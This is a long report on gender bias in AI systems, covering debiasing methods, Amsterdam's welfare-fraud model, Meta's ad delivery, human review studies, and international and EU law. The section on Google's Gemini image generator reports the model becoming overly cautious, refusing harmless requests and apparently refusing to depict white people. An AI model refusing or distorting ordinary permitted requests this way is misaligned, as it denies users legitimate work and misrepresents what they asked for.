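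Developers can also rebalance data, either by collecting more examples or by changing how much each existing example counts in training. The second method, reweighting, can be applied to the 200 course applicants. Overall, 40 per cent of them are qualified. To make gender irrelevant to the chance of being qualified, the developer would want 40 qualified and 60 unqualified people of each gender, and sets the weights accordingly:

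- each qualified woman counts as 40 ÷ 30 = 1.33 people;
- each qualified man counts as 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80;
- each unqualified woman counts as 60 ÷ 70 = 0.86;
- each unqualified man counts as 60 ÷ 50 = 1.20.

Training with these weights makes a model less likely to favour men. Reweighting pushes the model towards selecting men and women at equal rates, so a developer who uses it has already made part of the value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

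Amsterdam reweighted its data by nationality but not by gender. The first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Reweighting nearly removed that difference in tests, but it widened the gap between parents and other applicants.

From June to August 2023 the city used the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias had reversed. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. This helps to explain why the model flagged too many applicants, but not why it wrongly flagged women more often. With so few applications, chance may account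 for some of the difference.

The city ended the pilot in November 2023. Its tests had failed to predict how the model would behave in use, but the city found the problem within months through monitoring.

### Swapping words and adjusting training

For language models, developers can create counterfactual data by copying training sentences and swapping the gendered words. Suppose 100 sentences about nurses include 90 with "she" and 10 with "he". The swapped copies contain 90 with "he" and 10 with "she", so the combined set has 100 of each. The model would then not learn from these sentences to associate nurses with women more than with men.

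The method requires few resources, but it changes only the words on the developer's list. It would not change a sentence that implies gender through a hobby or a career break, and it can produce nonsense, such as a man recovering from childbirth. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, argued that methods based on fixed word substitutions are sensitive to wording and miss stereotypes that people express in many ways. Their method represents a stereotype as a concept and reduces the link between that concept and the model's output. It lowered gender bias in three models while keeping their performance on unrelated tasks competitive.

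*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) tested another adjustment by having a model fill in the missing pronoun in a sentence about a nurse or a doctor. The adjustment greatly reduced the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" for both jobs. This shows that developers can weaken a familiar association, but not that the model would treat a male and a female nurse equally if it had to choose one for promotion.

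Training on human feedback has the same weakness. The Llama 3.2 models and Rozado's hiring test showed that a model can remain biased even when its stated views or individual ratings look fair. A developer who checks only those could wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

Users can try to correct bias in a finished model through its instructions, but the results are unreliable. *Bias after Prompting* found that no such strategy consistently broke the link between a model's bias before and after prompting. One anti-stereotyping strategy still left a correlation of 0.87 between the two in one model. In two others the correlation became negative (−0.80 and −0.56), which suggests that those models had begun to lean the opposite way. The same instruction can therefore undercorrect bias in one product and overcorrect it in another.

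### Google's overcorrection

The best-known case of overcorrection is Google's image generator for its Gemini chatbot. Google released the feature in early February 2024 and stopped it from producing pictures of people about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the feature had apparently refused to show white people. Elon Musk and other critics called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

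Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the causes in a 2024 blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had adjusted the feature so that a request for football players, for example, would produce a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

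The controversy was mainly about race, but developers could make the same mistake with gender. If a user requests pictures of "a judge", a mixture of women and men is reasonable because the request doesn't specify gender. A picture of the US Supreme Court in 1950 should show only men, because all nine justices were men. A developer who rewards diversity in every picture will improve the pictures of judges but make the picture of the 1950 court inaccurate.

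Google's aim of correcting stereotypes in ordinary requests was sensible, and its failure doesn't show otherwise. Better testing would probably have revealed the problem, since the errors were easy to see. A developer needs at least two sets of test requests. One should leave gender open, to check for stereotypes, and the other should specify it, directly or through the historical setting, to check for accuracy. An improvement on one set should not count as a success if results on the other get worse.

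### Testing by group when gender is unknown

Testing a system's results separately for women and men is one of the measures best supported by evidence, because the companies in Buolamwini and Gebru's study soon reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. But the researchers had named those companies publicly, and a test that nobody outside the company sees may not create the same pressure.

The test also needs enough women. A standard approximation for the margin of error is:

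margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct results and *n* is the number of people. If a model is right for 83 per cent of 200 women, the margin is about 5 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 20 women with the same result, it is about 16 points, so only a very large bias would show. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned the city that a model could look fair to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women. Such bias is harder to detect in smaller groups.

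Many organisations don't know the gender of the people their systems assess. Under European data protection law, an organisation needs a legal basis to collect personal data and should not collect more than its purpose requires. Companies may also hesitate to ask, since a record of applicants' gender makes direct discrimination easier. About 41 per cent of the CVs in Kaya and Bogers' study stated the person's gender. The researchers inferred it for another 36 per cent, and it remained unknown for 23 per cent. Inferences can be wrong, and any method that sorts everyone into two groups leaves out people who are neither women nor men.

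One way around the shortage is to run paired tests with invented people, which need no personal data but miss errors like those of the liver disease software. Such errors show up only in real records. Amsterdam found a workable compromise for testing with these. Data protection law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse Reports individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only the totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. It would be better for an independent body with secure access to the records to run the tests.

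### Does human review catch the bias?

Many policies rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this approach in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 other people, the "applicants", added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models had each applicant's gender and nationality as inputs and strongly favoured men. The "fair" models did not have that information.

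Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Some had advice from a generic model, some from a fair one, and some had none. They earned more if they chose applicants who had performed well. The researchers told those who had the generic model's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, even though they had received a warning, so their review did not prevent discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded in its summary that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination.

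Kaya and Bogers found a more favourable result with real recruiters. They studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters could start with a list of candidates that AI software recommended or search the CV database themselves. Recruiters who worked without the AI produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's. Recruiters who first looked through the recommendations and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

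The two studies' results probably differ because of what the reviewers could see and do. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender in its search results, and its recruiters can add people whom the software missed. The professionals in the experiment saw each applicant's gender and could only accept or reject the AI's choice. The Danish result is weaker evidence of causation, because recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry or how difficult the vacancy seemed. Kaya also works for Jobindex, and the company does not know which candidates employers hired.

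Reviewing every decision is expensive. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested sending the most suspicious decisions to a reviewer first. Reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest measured bias found 55 per cent of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6 per cent for a random selection. Half of the harmed candidates were in the top 1 per cent, so an employer with 10,000 applications could find that half by reviewing 100 decisions. Reviewing another 400 would find only a few more. Starting with the most suspicious decisions is a good use of a small budget, but an employer that stopped at 5 per cent would miss almost half of the people harmed.

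### Monitoring and complaints after release

Meta's advertising system is a rare case in which outsiders could measure a correction after release. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, the company had to reduce differences by gender and race in who saw housing advertisements. The gender gap is the difference between women's share of an advertisement's views and their share of the users it could have reached. If women made up 50 per cent of those users but accounted for 60 per cent of the views, the gap would be 10 points. The settlement required a gap below 10 points for 91.7 per cent of advertisements with at least 1,000 views.

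For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought pairs of identical advertisements and switched Meta's correction on for one in each pair. In all 18 tests on race, the gap was above 10 points without the correction and below 10 with it. In 15 of the 18 tests on gender, the gap was below 5 points even without the correction, so these tests show little about how well it works for women.

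The correction also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by an average of 9.82 per cent and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02 per cent. In four of six tests with an advertisement for a hair product, both groups compared saw it less. The gap had narrowed partly because the system showed the advertisement less to the better-served group, without showing it more to the other. Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, dividing the budget equally between four groups defined by gender and race. In most of their tests, this reached more people in every group for the same money, so the loss of reach came from Meta's design and was not an unavoidable result of making delivery fairer.

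Meta had also voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit advertisements. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as one of these, the gap by race stayed above 10 points, close to the result with no correction. One advertisement is limited evidence, but it suggests that a company may do less where nobody requires it to meet a target. An outside reviewer paid by Meta checks the housing figures every four months, but it sees only totals that Meta supplies and can do little to verify them.

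Complaints are a poor way to discover this kind of bias, because people who were never shown a job advertisement don't know they missed it. Journalists, civil rights auditors and academics exposed the problem at Meta, and Amsterdam found the bias in its pilot through its own checks. A complaints procedure can still help correct individual mistakes if people know an AI system was involved and someone has the power to change the decision.

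### What it costs

Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. The estimate covers the whole project, so only part of the money went on fairness. The bias checks may have saved money, because the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the right ones. The city then returned to its caseworkers, whose bias against women it had documented. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

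Making a model fairer can also reduce its accuracy. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, removing gender and nationality lowered the accuracy of the banking model from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent, or about seven more mistakes per 100 people. This drop can't be generalised to other gender equality measures, because the researchers removed two characteristics at once, trained the models on only 528 people and did not keep a separate set of people for a final test. Other corrections, such as dividing Meta's advertising budget, cost little or nothing. Better data would make a model that misses illness in women both fairer and more accurate.

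### A playbook for marketers and a guide for governments

UN Women's practical tool, the 3Cs playbook, covers only a small part of this work. The Unstereotype Alliance wrote it for marketers who use generative AI. Mars led the working group, which included Microsoft, Unilever and Getty Images. When it launched the playbook, the Alliance warned that the industry's efforts against AI bias were "minimal and insufficient", according to The Media Leader's *Unstereotype Alliance launches AI framework for responsible advertising*.

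The Alliance first asks marketers to judge the risk to their brand by how far the material represents people's identities and how visible it will be to the public. Using AI to draft a first brief is low-risk. Inventing a human character for an advertisement is high-risk, while inventing a fantasy creature falls in between. The three skills then follow the order of the work.

"Curate" concerns data. The Alliance advises marketers to find out what data the AI tool was trained on and what its developer did about bias, check whether a newer or more specialised tool would do better, and supply their own varied reference material. It also suggests asking the tool about gaps in its training data. The answer may provide ideas, but a chatbot's account of itself can't replace information from the developer.

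"Craft" concerns prompts, the instructions a user gives the tool. A prompt should give the tool a role and explain the goal, the audience, the brand's values and the sources to use. Asking for several women engineers in a picture is likely to work better than a general request to avoid stereotypes. Models fill gaps in a prompt with their own defaults, and many stereotypes get into pictures this way. The Alliance therefore overstates its case when it tells marketers that AI won't consider anything they leave out of the prompt.

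"Control" concerns human review. The Alliance advises teams to check material at fixed points, use the same criteria each time, decide how to correct problems and report what they learn to the AI supplier. It also advises them to compare outputs in batches and side by side. Of these steps, comparison has the best support from research, since a stereotype shows up only across many outputs. The Alliance acknowledges that reviewers can bring their own bias back in. It offers a partial solution, having AI check their decisions, which may help if the AI and the reviewer have different biases.

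The playbook includes no test of whether teams that follow it make less stereotyped advertising. The Alliance could run one fairly easily by giving 100 teams the same brief, randomly assigning half of them to use the playbook, and having people who don't know which teams used it count the roles given to women and men. Until someone does this, the closest evidence is indirect. It shows that prompts reduce bias unreliably and that human review works in some settings and fails in others.

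*Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations* (Hellegren Létourneau, November 2024) covers much more of the lifecycle, but it is for governments. It sets out 14 recommendations and an eight-step plan for carrying them out. The Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative, commissioned the guide, and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, helped produce it. More than 200 people from over 50 countries took part in the consultations, according to *AI for everyone?*. The partnership's member governments did not approve the guide, so it does not represent their position.

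| Stage | 3Cs playbook | 2024 policy guide |
|---|---|---|
| Before building or use | Ask whether AI is right for the task | Require human rights impact assessments and give the public a right to take part |
| Data | Check the tool's sources and add varied references | Allow the use of sensitive personal data, and protect communities' rights over their data |
| Testing | Compare outputs in batches | Audit systems for direct and indirect discrimination |
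| After release | Report problems to the supplier | Let equality bodies complain without a named victim, and make discrimination easier to prove |

The guide addresses several of the problems that arose in practice. It advises governments to pay the members of marginalised groups they consult, and to report back on how their contributions were used. Letting equality bodies act without a named victim would help when nobody can see how a system treated other people. But like the playbook, the guide illustrates its advice with promising examples rather than measured results, and it does not specify whether to aim for equal selection rates or equal true positive rates.

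Neither document is a manual for engineers who train models. A government can require an audit without knowing how to fix the faults the audit finds. Microsoft helped write the playbook, but the playbook doesn't commit the company to anything as an AI developer.

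## What do laws and international commitments already require?

The 3Cs playbook and the 2024 policy guide are voluntary. Some treaties and laws, however, require governments, AI developers or employers to prevent discrimination against women. Most cover AI only because they apply to every kind of decision. The EU has postponed the most detailed duties on biased AI until the end of 2027 or later.

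### How many countries address gender and AI?

As evidence of a policy gap, UN Women cited the fact that only 24 of 138 countries mentioned gender in a national AI strategy. The count comes from *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of countries by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank.

One researcher in each country answered 98 questions on each of 19 topics, including gender equality. The researchers looked for three kinds of evidence from November 2021 to November 2023, and a separate team reviewed what they found. Twenty-four countries had a government framework on gender and AI. In 37, the government had taken some action, with or without a framework. In 67, at least one university, company or civil society group was working on the subject.

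UN Women described the 24 too narrowly, because the Index's "frameworks" include laws, regulations, policies and guidelines as well as strategies. The Center's own announcement, *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024), used the broader term. The difference may affect only a few countries, because in most, a national AI strategy was the main or only framework.

The total of 138 is more misleading because only 39 per cent of the countries, or about 54, had a national AI strategy. Even if all 24 countries had mentioned gender in their strategies, about 30 others would have had strategies that did not mention it, and 84 would have had no strategy. Stanford HAI cautions that a low score on the Index often reflects early-stage AI use or limited administrative capacity, rather than disregard for the topic.

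UN Women's second figure, that 18 countries had "substantive" provisions, is harder to trace. Global Government Forum attributed both figures to a 2025 UN Women study but did not name it. *Innovation and Technology*, a page from UN Women's Asia-Pacific office, has the same sentence without a source. Adams and colleagues did not measure the quality of frameworks, so the 18 can't come directly from the Index. Someone else must have judged which provisions were substantive.

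The most likely source is a brief on gender that uses the Index's data. Global Center on AI Governance's *Unpacking AI’s Human Rights Challenges* lists it in a series that the Center presented in March 2025, which would fit the date but not the author. Another candidate is UNESCO's 2024 study on gender and AI. But 18 out of 24 would mean that three-quarters of the countries that mentioned gender treated it seriously, while GCED Clearinghouse, an education resource site, reports that UNESCO's study found such countries often "only scratching the surface". Nobody can check what "substantive" meant until UN Women names its source.

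### Fifty-five countries, and two different 24s

The Center published the Index's second edition in July 2026, alongside the Geneva dialogue and weeks after UN Women used the old figures. The new results come from the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the evidence | November 2021 to November 2023 | November 2023 to September 2025 |
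| Countries assessed | 138 | 135 |
| Countries with a framework on gender and AI | 24 (17%) | 55 (41%) |
| Countries with such a framework and evidence of its implementation | No comparable count | 24 (44% of the 55) |

The first edition found that 24 countries had written something about gender and AI, and the second found that 24 had both written something and begun to act on it. The matching figures are a coincidence and don't mean that nothing changed in two years.

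The Center also reported that 29 countries had addressed gender and AI for the first time since the first edition. Adding these to the original 24 gives 53, two short of 55, and the Center's announcement does not include an explanation for the difference. The set of countries changed between editions, so two countries with gender frameworks may have joined the Index without being counted as "new". The Center may also have corrected older data. In either case, the number of countries more than doubled.

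The 55 countries' record on implementation is less impressive. The researchers found evidence of implementation for 44 per cent of active frameworks on gender, compared with 55 per cent across all topics. The standard was also fairly low, since a budget, programme or consultation could count. A government could meet it by consulting women's groups about an AI system, even if it then ignored them, as Amsterdam largely did with its benefit recipients.

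Of 215 recent frameworks on all AI topics, 164 were also non-binding, so they cannot be enforced. Only 49 countries had any framework on misinformation and violence involving AI. APC, an international network that campaigns for internet rights, found that frameworks often refer to fairness or inclusion without providing for audits, indicators or other ways to put them into practice.

### The women's rights convention

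The strongest international commitment is the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1979. It binds the 189 states that have joined it. The United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, signed the convention in 1980 but never ratified it and so is not bound.

CEDAW doesn't mention AI, but some of its provisions cover it. Article 1 defines discrimination as a distinction based on sex that has the "effect or purpose" of impairing women's rights, so a biased AI system can be discriminatory even if nobody intended the bias. Article 2 obliges states to take all appropriate measures "to eliminate discrimination against women by any person, organization or enterprise", so a government's duty applies even when a private company built the software.

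Article 5 of CEDAW requires states to take measures to change social patterns based on "stereotyped roles for men and women". Most national discrimination laws have no equivalent. They protect a woman who loses a job or a loan because of her sex, but they seldom help when a chatbot writes thousands of stories in which the nurse is a woman and the doctor is a man. CEDAW gives UN Women a legal argument for asking governments to act on such stereotypes.

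Enforcement is weak. A committee of 23 experts reviews reports from each state and publishes recommendations. Women can also complain to the committee about a state that has accepted an additional protocol, usually after they have tried the national courts. The committee can't fine a government and has no power over companies. The phrase "all appropriate measures" also lets each state decide whether to require testing of AI systems, unless the committee or a court decides otherwise.

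### UNESCO's gender chapter and the Global Digital Compact

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is far more specific. In its chapter on gender, states agreed that they "must ensure" that the rights and safety of girls and women "are not violated at any stage of the AI system life cycle". Governments had therefore already accepted UN Women's central 2026 demand, in almost the same words, nearly five years earlier.

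The chapter also asks states to set aside public money for gender-responsive schemes, to include a gender action plan in their digital policies, and to make sure that "gender stereotyping and discriminatory biases are not translated into AI systems". UNESCO calls it a "concrete commitment" by 194 member states. UNESCO had 193 members when member states adopted the text, and the United States rejoined in 2023.

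The Recommendation is not binding, even though it uses the word "must". Member states have to report to UNESCO on what they have done, but they face no penalty for doing nothing. UNESCO has produced two tools to help. An ethical impact assessment covers individual systems, and a readiness assessment examines a country's laws, institutions and education and reports on the gaps. *UNESCO Women4Ethical AI Conference*, from IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes both tools as starting points.

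According to Stanford HAI, most of the countries that have begun or finished UNESCO's readiness assessment are in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, or South and Southeast Asia. Most leading AI producers, including the United States, China and many Western European states, have not taken part. This doesn't necessarily mean they are indifferent, because UNESCO designed the assessment for countries at an early stage of AI policy. But their absence means the process has little influence in the countries where companies train the most widely used models.

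The Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, is also non-binding. In it, governments promised to "mainstream a gender perspective" in digital cooperation and to counter violence against women that technology causes or amplifies. AUDRi, a digital rights campaign, notes that both the Compact and the UN's later review of its information society goals affirm gender equality.

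Few of the measures Molinier proposed for the Compact on UN Women's behalf became obligations. States did not agree to mandatory gender impact assessments, rules on liability or a ban on systems below a baseline standard. The Compact's main practical result for AI was the creation of new bodies, including a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that met in Geneva in July 2026. These two bodies can keep the subject under discussion, but neither can order a developer to test a model.

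### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty.

Article 10 requires the parties to adopt or maintain measures so that activities throughout the AI lifecycle "respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination". They must also take measures to overcome inequalities, in line with their existing human rights obligations. Another article requires them to identify, assess and reduce the risks AI systems pose to human rights, and to repeat the process as needed.

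The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by members of the Council. Signing it does not by itself bind a state to carry it out. Its duties are also weaker for companies than for governments. States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private firms that act for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the same obligations or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". A bank's credit scoring could therefore be subject to detailed rules in one country and to little more than guidance in another.

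*The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) found that AI rules tend to absorb gender into broader human rights frameworks, as Article 10 does. One advantage is that courts and regulators already know how to apply equality law. But a general duty to respect equality doesn't explicitly require a ministry to check whether a model misses illness more often in women than in men, or to collect the data needed to do so.

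### The UN Working Group's 2026 report

On 24 June 2026, two days after UN Women published its call, another UN body, the Working Group on discrimination against women and girls, made a similar demand. The UN Human Rights Council appoints the group's members, who are independent experts. The Human Rights Council (2026) lists their report as *Women’s and girls’ rights and artificial intelligence and related digital technologies*.

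The experts asked for regulation that takes account of gender and human rights. *A call for gender responsive regulation in a new digital age* (Mullen, 2026) reports that their chair, Claudia Flores, named four harms to women and girls: autonomous weapons, environmental costs, violence that technology makes easier, and mass surveillance. Of these, UN Women's six points cover only the violence. The experts also wanted regulation to correct algorithmic bias and criminalize technology-assisted abuse. They thought the best foundations for regulation were data protection and constructive work with technology companies.

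The experts were clearer than UN Women about who is responsible. They concluded that states have the duty to protect human rights and can't leave that protection to the market. A report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights from the week before took the same approach, setting out states' obligations across the whole AI lifecycle, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) describes.

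Both reports are expert readings of treaties that states have already joined. They create no new law, and a national court or parliament may adopt or ignore them. The political response was favorable. Mullen reports that every speaker acknowledged both benefits and dangers, and that Kenya, speaking for the African states, and Iceland, speaking for the Nordic and Baltic states, were among those worried about fake intimate images, surveillance and unequal access. In *HRC62* (2026), a statement to the same session, the European Union supported the call and claimed to be "at the forefront of developing and enforcing ethical and gender-responsive regulatory systems".

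### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's claim rests largely on its AI Act of 2024, which binds companies directly. Besides the ban on nudification, the Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, decides on promotion or dismissal, scores people's credit, marks exams or helps to decide who receives public benefits. The table summarises the duties most relevant to gender bias.

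| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Developer | Relevant data that sufficiently represent the people on whom customers will use the system |
| Bias checks | Developer | Examine the data for bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it |
| Instructions for customers | Developer | Report accuracy, where appropriate for particular groups of people |
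| Feedback | Developer of a system that keeps learning after release | Reduce the risk that biased outputs become new training data |
| Input data | Organisation using the system | Make sure that any data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Rights assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance | Before first use, identify who may be harmed and how, and plan human oversight and complaints |

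These duties cover several of the ways bias enters a system. The data rule addresses women missing from medical records, and the feedback rule addresses a hiring model that learns from its own past choices. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also lets developers process some especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if they need it to find and correct bias and they follow strict safeguards. European law does not classify a person's sex as especially sensitive data, so developers usually need this permission only to check for combined effects, such as bias against migrant women. De Zwart's warning to Amsterdam was about this problem.

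These requirements leave large gaps. A private employer that buys a hiring tool does not have to do a rights assessment, although it knows more than the developer about how its recruiters use the rankings. Salary advice from a general chatbot probably falls outside the high-risk list, so the bias checks would not cover the kind of advice seen in the tests, where models suggested lower pay for women. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, including any methods it used to detect bias in its data, but this does not require the model to pass a test.

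The Act also sets no limit on how much a system's results may differ between women and men, and it doesn't specify whether selection rates or true positive rates should be equal. It requires developers to look for bias that could lead to discrimination prohibited by other EU laws, and it relies on those laws to define discrimination. The Act mentions gender equality in an article on voluntary codes of conduct, which companies may adopt for any kind of AI system.

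Amsterdam took many of the same steps with its welfare model, which still turned out to be biased in the pilot. A legal duty to take these steps would not have made the model fair, but it could force less careful organisations to run the checks that led Amsterdam to stop.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed above, and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The amendment took effect on 27 July, a month after the EU described itself to the Human Rights Council as a leader in enforcement.

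The technical standards setting out how companies could comply were not ready, which was a reasonable argument for some delay. But the delay harms applicants whom a biased tool rejects in the meantime. That harm may continue after the rules take effect, because they will generally not apply to a hiring tool that a company is already selling by then, unless its developer later makes significant changes to the design.

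### How discrimination law reaches an algorithm

Ordinary discrimination law already applies to employers, so they can't use the delay as a defence. Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of their sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Neither kind requires intent.

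Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the employer's software rejects everyone who has had a career break of more than a year. Sixty of the women and ten of the men have had one, so the software passes 70 per cent of the women and 95 per cent of the men. The software has no information about anyone's sex, so this is not direct discrimination, but the rule clearly disadvantages women. The employer would have to show why people with a break could not do the job, and why it could not check their skills another way.

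An AI model can make accurate predictions and still break the law. In 2011 the EU's highest court ruled that insurers could no longer charge women and men different prices on the basis of sex, even though accident rates and life expectancy differ between them. An AI model that used sex to predict how much a customer would cost an insurer would break the same rule.

A rejected job applicant will find it difficult to prove how software reached its decision, but EU law gives her some help. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In *Danfoss*, a Danish case from 1989, the European Court of Justice applied this idea to a pay system that employees could not understand. Once a woman had shown that women in a fairly large group earned less than men on average, the employer had to prove that the system was fair. The reasoning suits an AI tool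 that nobody outside the company can inspect, although an applicant would still need figures on how it treated other people.

A Dutch case shows how organisations can supply those figures. Global Witness, a campaign group, bought job advertisements on Facebook without asking Meta to favour either sex, and found that Meta's software showed some mostly to women and others mostly to men. Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights foundation complained to the country's equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In February 2025 the Institute concluded that the software indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex.

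The complaint did not need an individual victim, because the Netherlands lets organisations complain on behalf of a wider group, as the 2024 policy guide recommends. But the Institute's decisions are not legally binding, and it can't impose fines. Meta's settlement in the United States, by contrast, gave the company a numerical target and an outside reviewer.

American law has a rule similar to the ban on indirect discrimination, but the federal government has given enforcing it low priority since April 2025. Individuals can still sue, and may be able to sue software suppliers as well as employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant, Derek Mobley, to proceed with claims against the software company Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. His claims concern race, age and disability, but the same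 reasoning could apply to sex. If courts accept it, suppliers could not leave responsibility for bias entirely to their customers.

Some countries address algorithmic discrimination in their employment law. Adams and colleagues report that Portugal amended its Labour Code in 2023 to apply workers' right to equal treatment to decisions based on algorithms. Union representatives there can also obtain the criteria that an algorithm uses. Greece requires employers to carry out impact assessments and lets labour inspectors punish those that don't. Both laws make it easier to find evidence of bias, which is usually the hardest part of a discrimination case.

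Discrimination law protects men in the same way. An employer whose model slightly favours women, as most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' study did, could face a claim from a man it rejected. The law also limits how a company can correct bias against women. In 1995 the EU's court ruled that a German public employer could not automatically prefer women over equally qualified men, even in grades where women were underrepresented. Two years later the court accepted a preference that allowed exceptions for individual men. Software that adjusted scores to equalise women's and men's selection rates, without assessing candidates individually, could therefore be unlawful. Removing the cause of the bias, such as a poor label or an unnecessary rule about career breaks, is legally safer.

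### Chile's strategy and what followed

National AI strategies rarely create rights that people can enforce in court, but they can change what a government buys. Few deal with gender in detail. In Asia, 14 countries had published AI policies by 2023, but only Malaysia and Pakistan had included explicit references, targets or initiatives on gender equality, according to Global Government Forum's *Asian Development Bank calls on governments to harness AI for gender equality*.

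APC names Chile, along with Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, as a promising model. Chile's 2021 national AI policy has a section on gender that aims to bring more women into AI research and industry and to make the use of AI fairer to women. The policy also aims to improve how public bodies buy AI systems.

The clearest result is in public purchasing. Adams and colleagues describe how Chile's government, in its standard bidding documents for AI projects, asks suppliers to use statistical measures of fairness and analyse their systems for bias. Suppliers that want the contract then have a commercial reason to test for bias before release, even without a general law on AI. This is a modest version of what UN Women means by acting at every stage, and other governments could copy it quickly.

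Chile ranked 14th of 135 countries in the Index's second edition, with 61.91 points out of 100. That score covers AI policy as a whole and gives little information about how Chilean women fare. The bidding documents apply only to systems the state buys, not to those a private bank or employer uses. To find out whether the documents work, the government would have to publish suppliers' bias analyses and then compare the systems' results for women and men once they are in use.

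## How did governments, companies and critics respond?

Chile uses public purchasing to make AI suppliers test for bias. The United States, a much bigger customer, has used it since 2025 to keep what its government calls "woke AI" out of federal agencies. UN Women was therefore appealing to governments that already disagreed about what makes an AI system fair. At the Geneva meetings in July 2026, senior UN figures spoke about the abuse of women, but the co-chairs afterwards listed four main points of agreement that mention children and not women.

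### Before the Geneva meetings

On 11 June, more than 60 heads of UN agencies, ambassadors and leaders of civil society organisations met at the EU's delegation in Geneva to discuss gender equality in AI, according to International Gender Champions' *Summer meeting of the Geneva Gender Champions*. They thought that a few companies and countries were shaping AI, largely outside international organisations, but that diplomats could still influence technical standards, public purchasing, regulation and the agendas of global meetings. They also thought a lack of technical expertise should not hold up the discussion.

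The UN had invited written submissions to the Dialogue and received more than 1,500. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries to develop, use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. The Gender in Digital Coalition (2026), an alliance that campaigns for women's digital rights, presented its demands as a matter of safety, arguing that an AI system that enables deepfakes or surveillance-based abuse is not trustworthy "by any standard". This was a sensible way to get them onto an agenda that already included safe AI, but it did not address capacity-building, the governments' top priority.

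### Who raised gender at the Dialogue?

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Other accounts give 4,200, probably because that figure includes everyone who registered.

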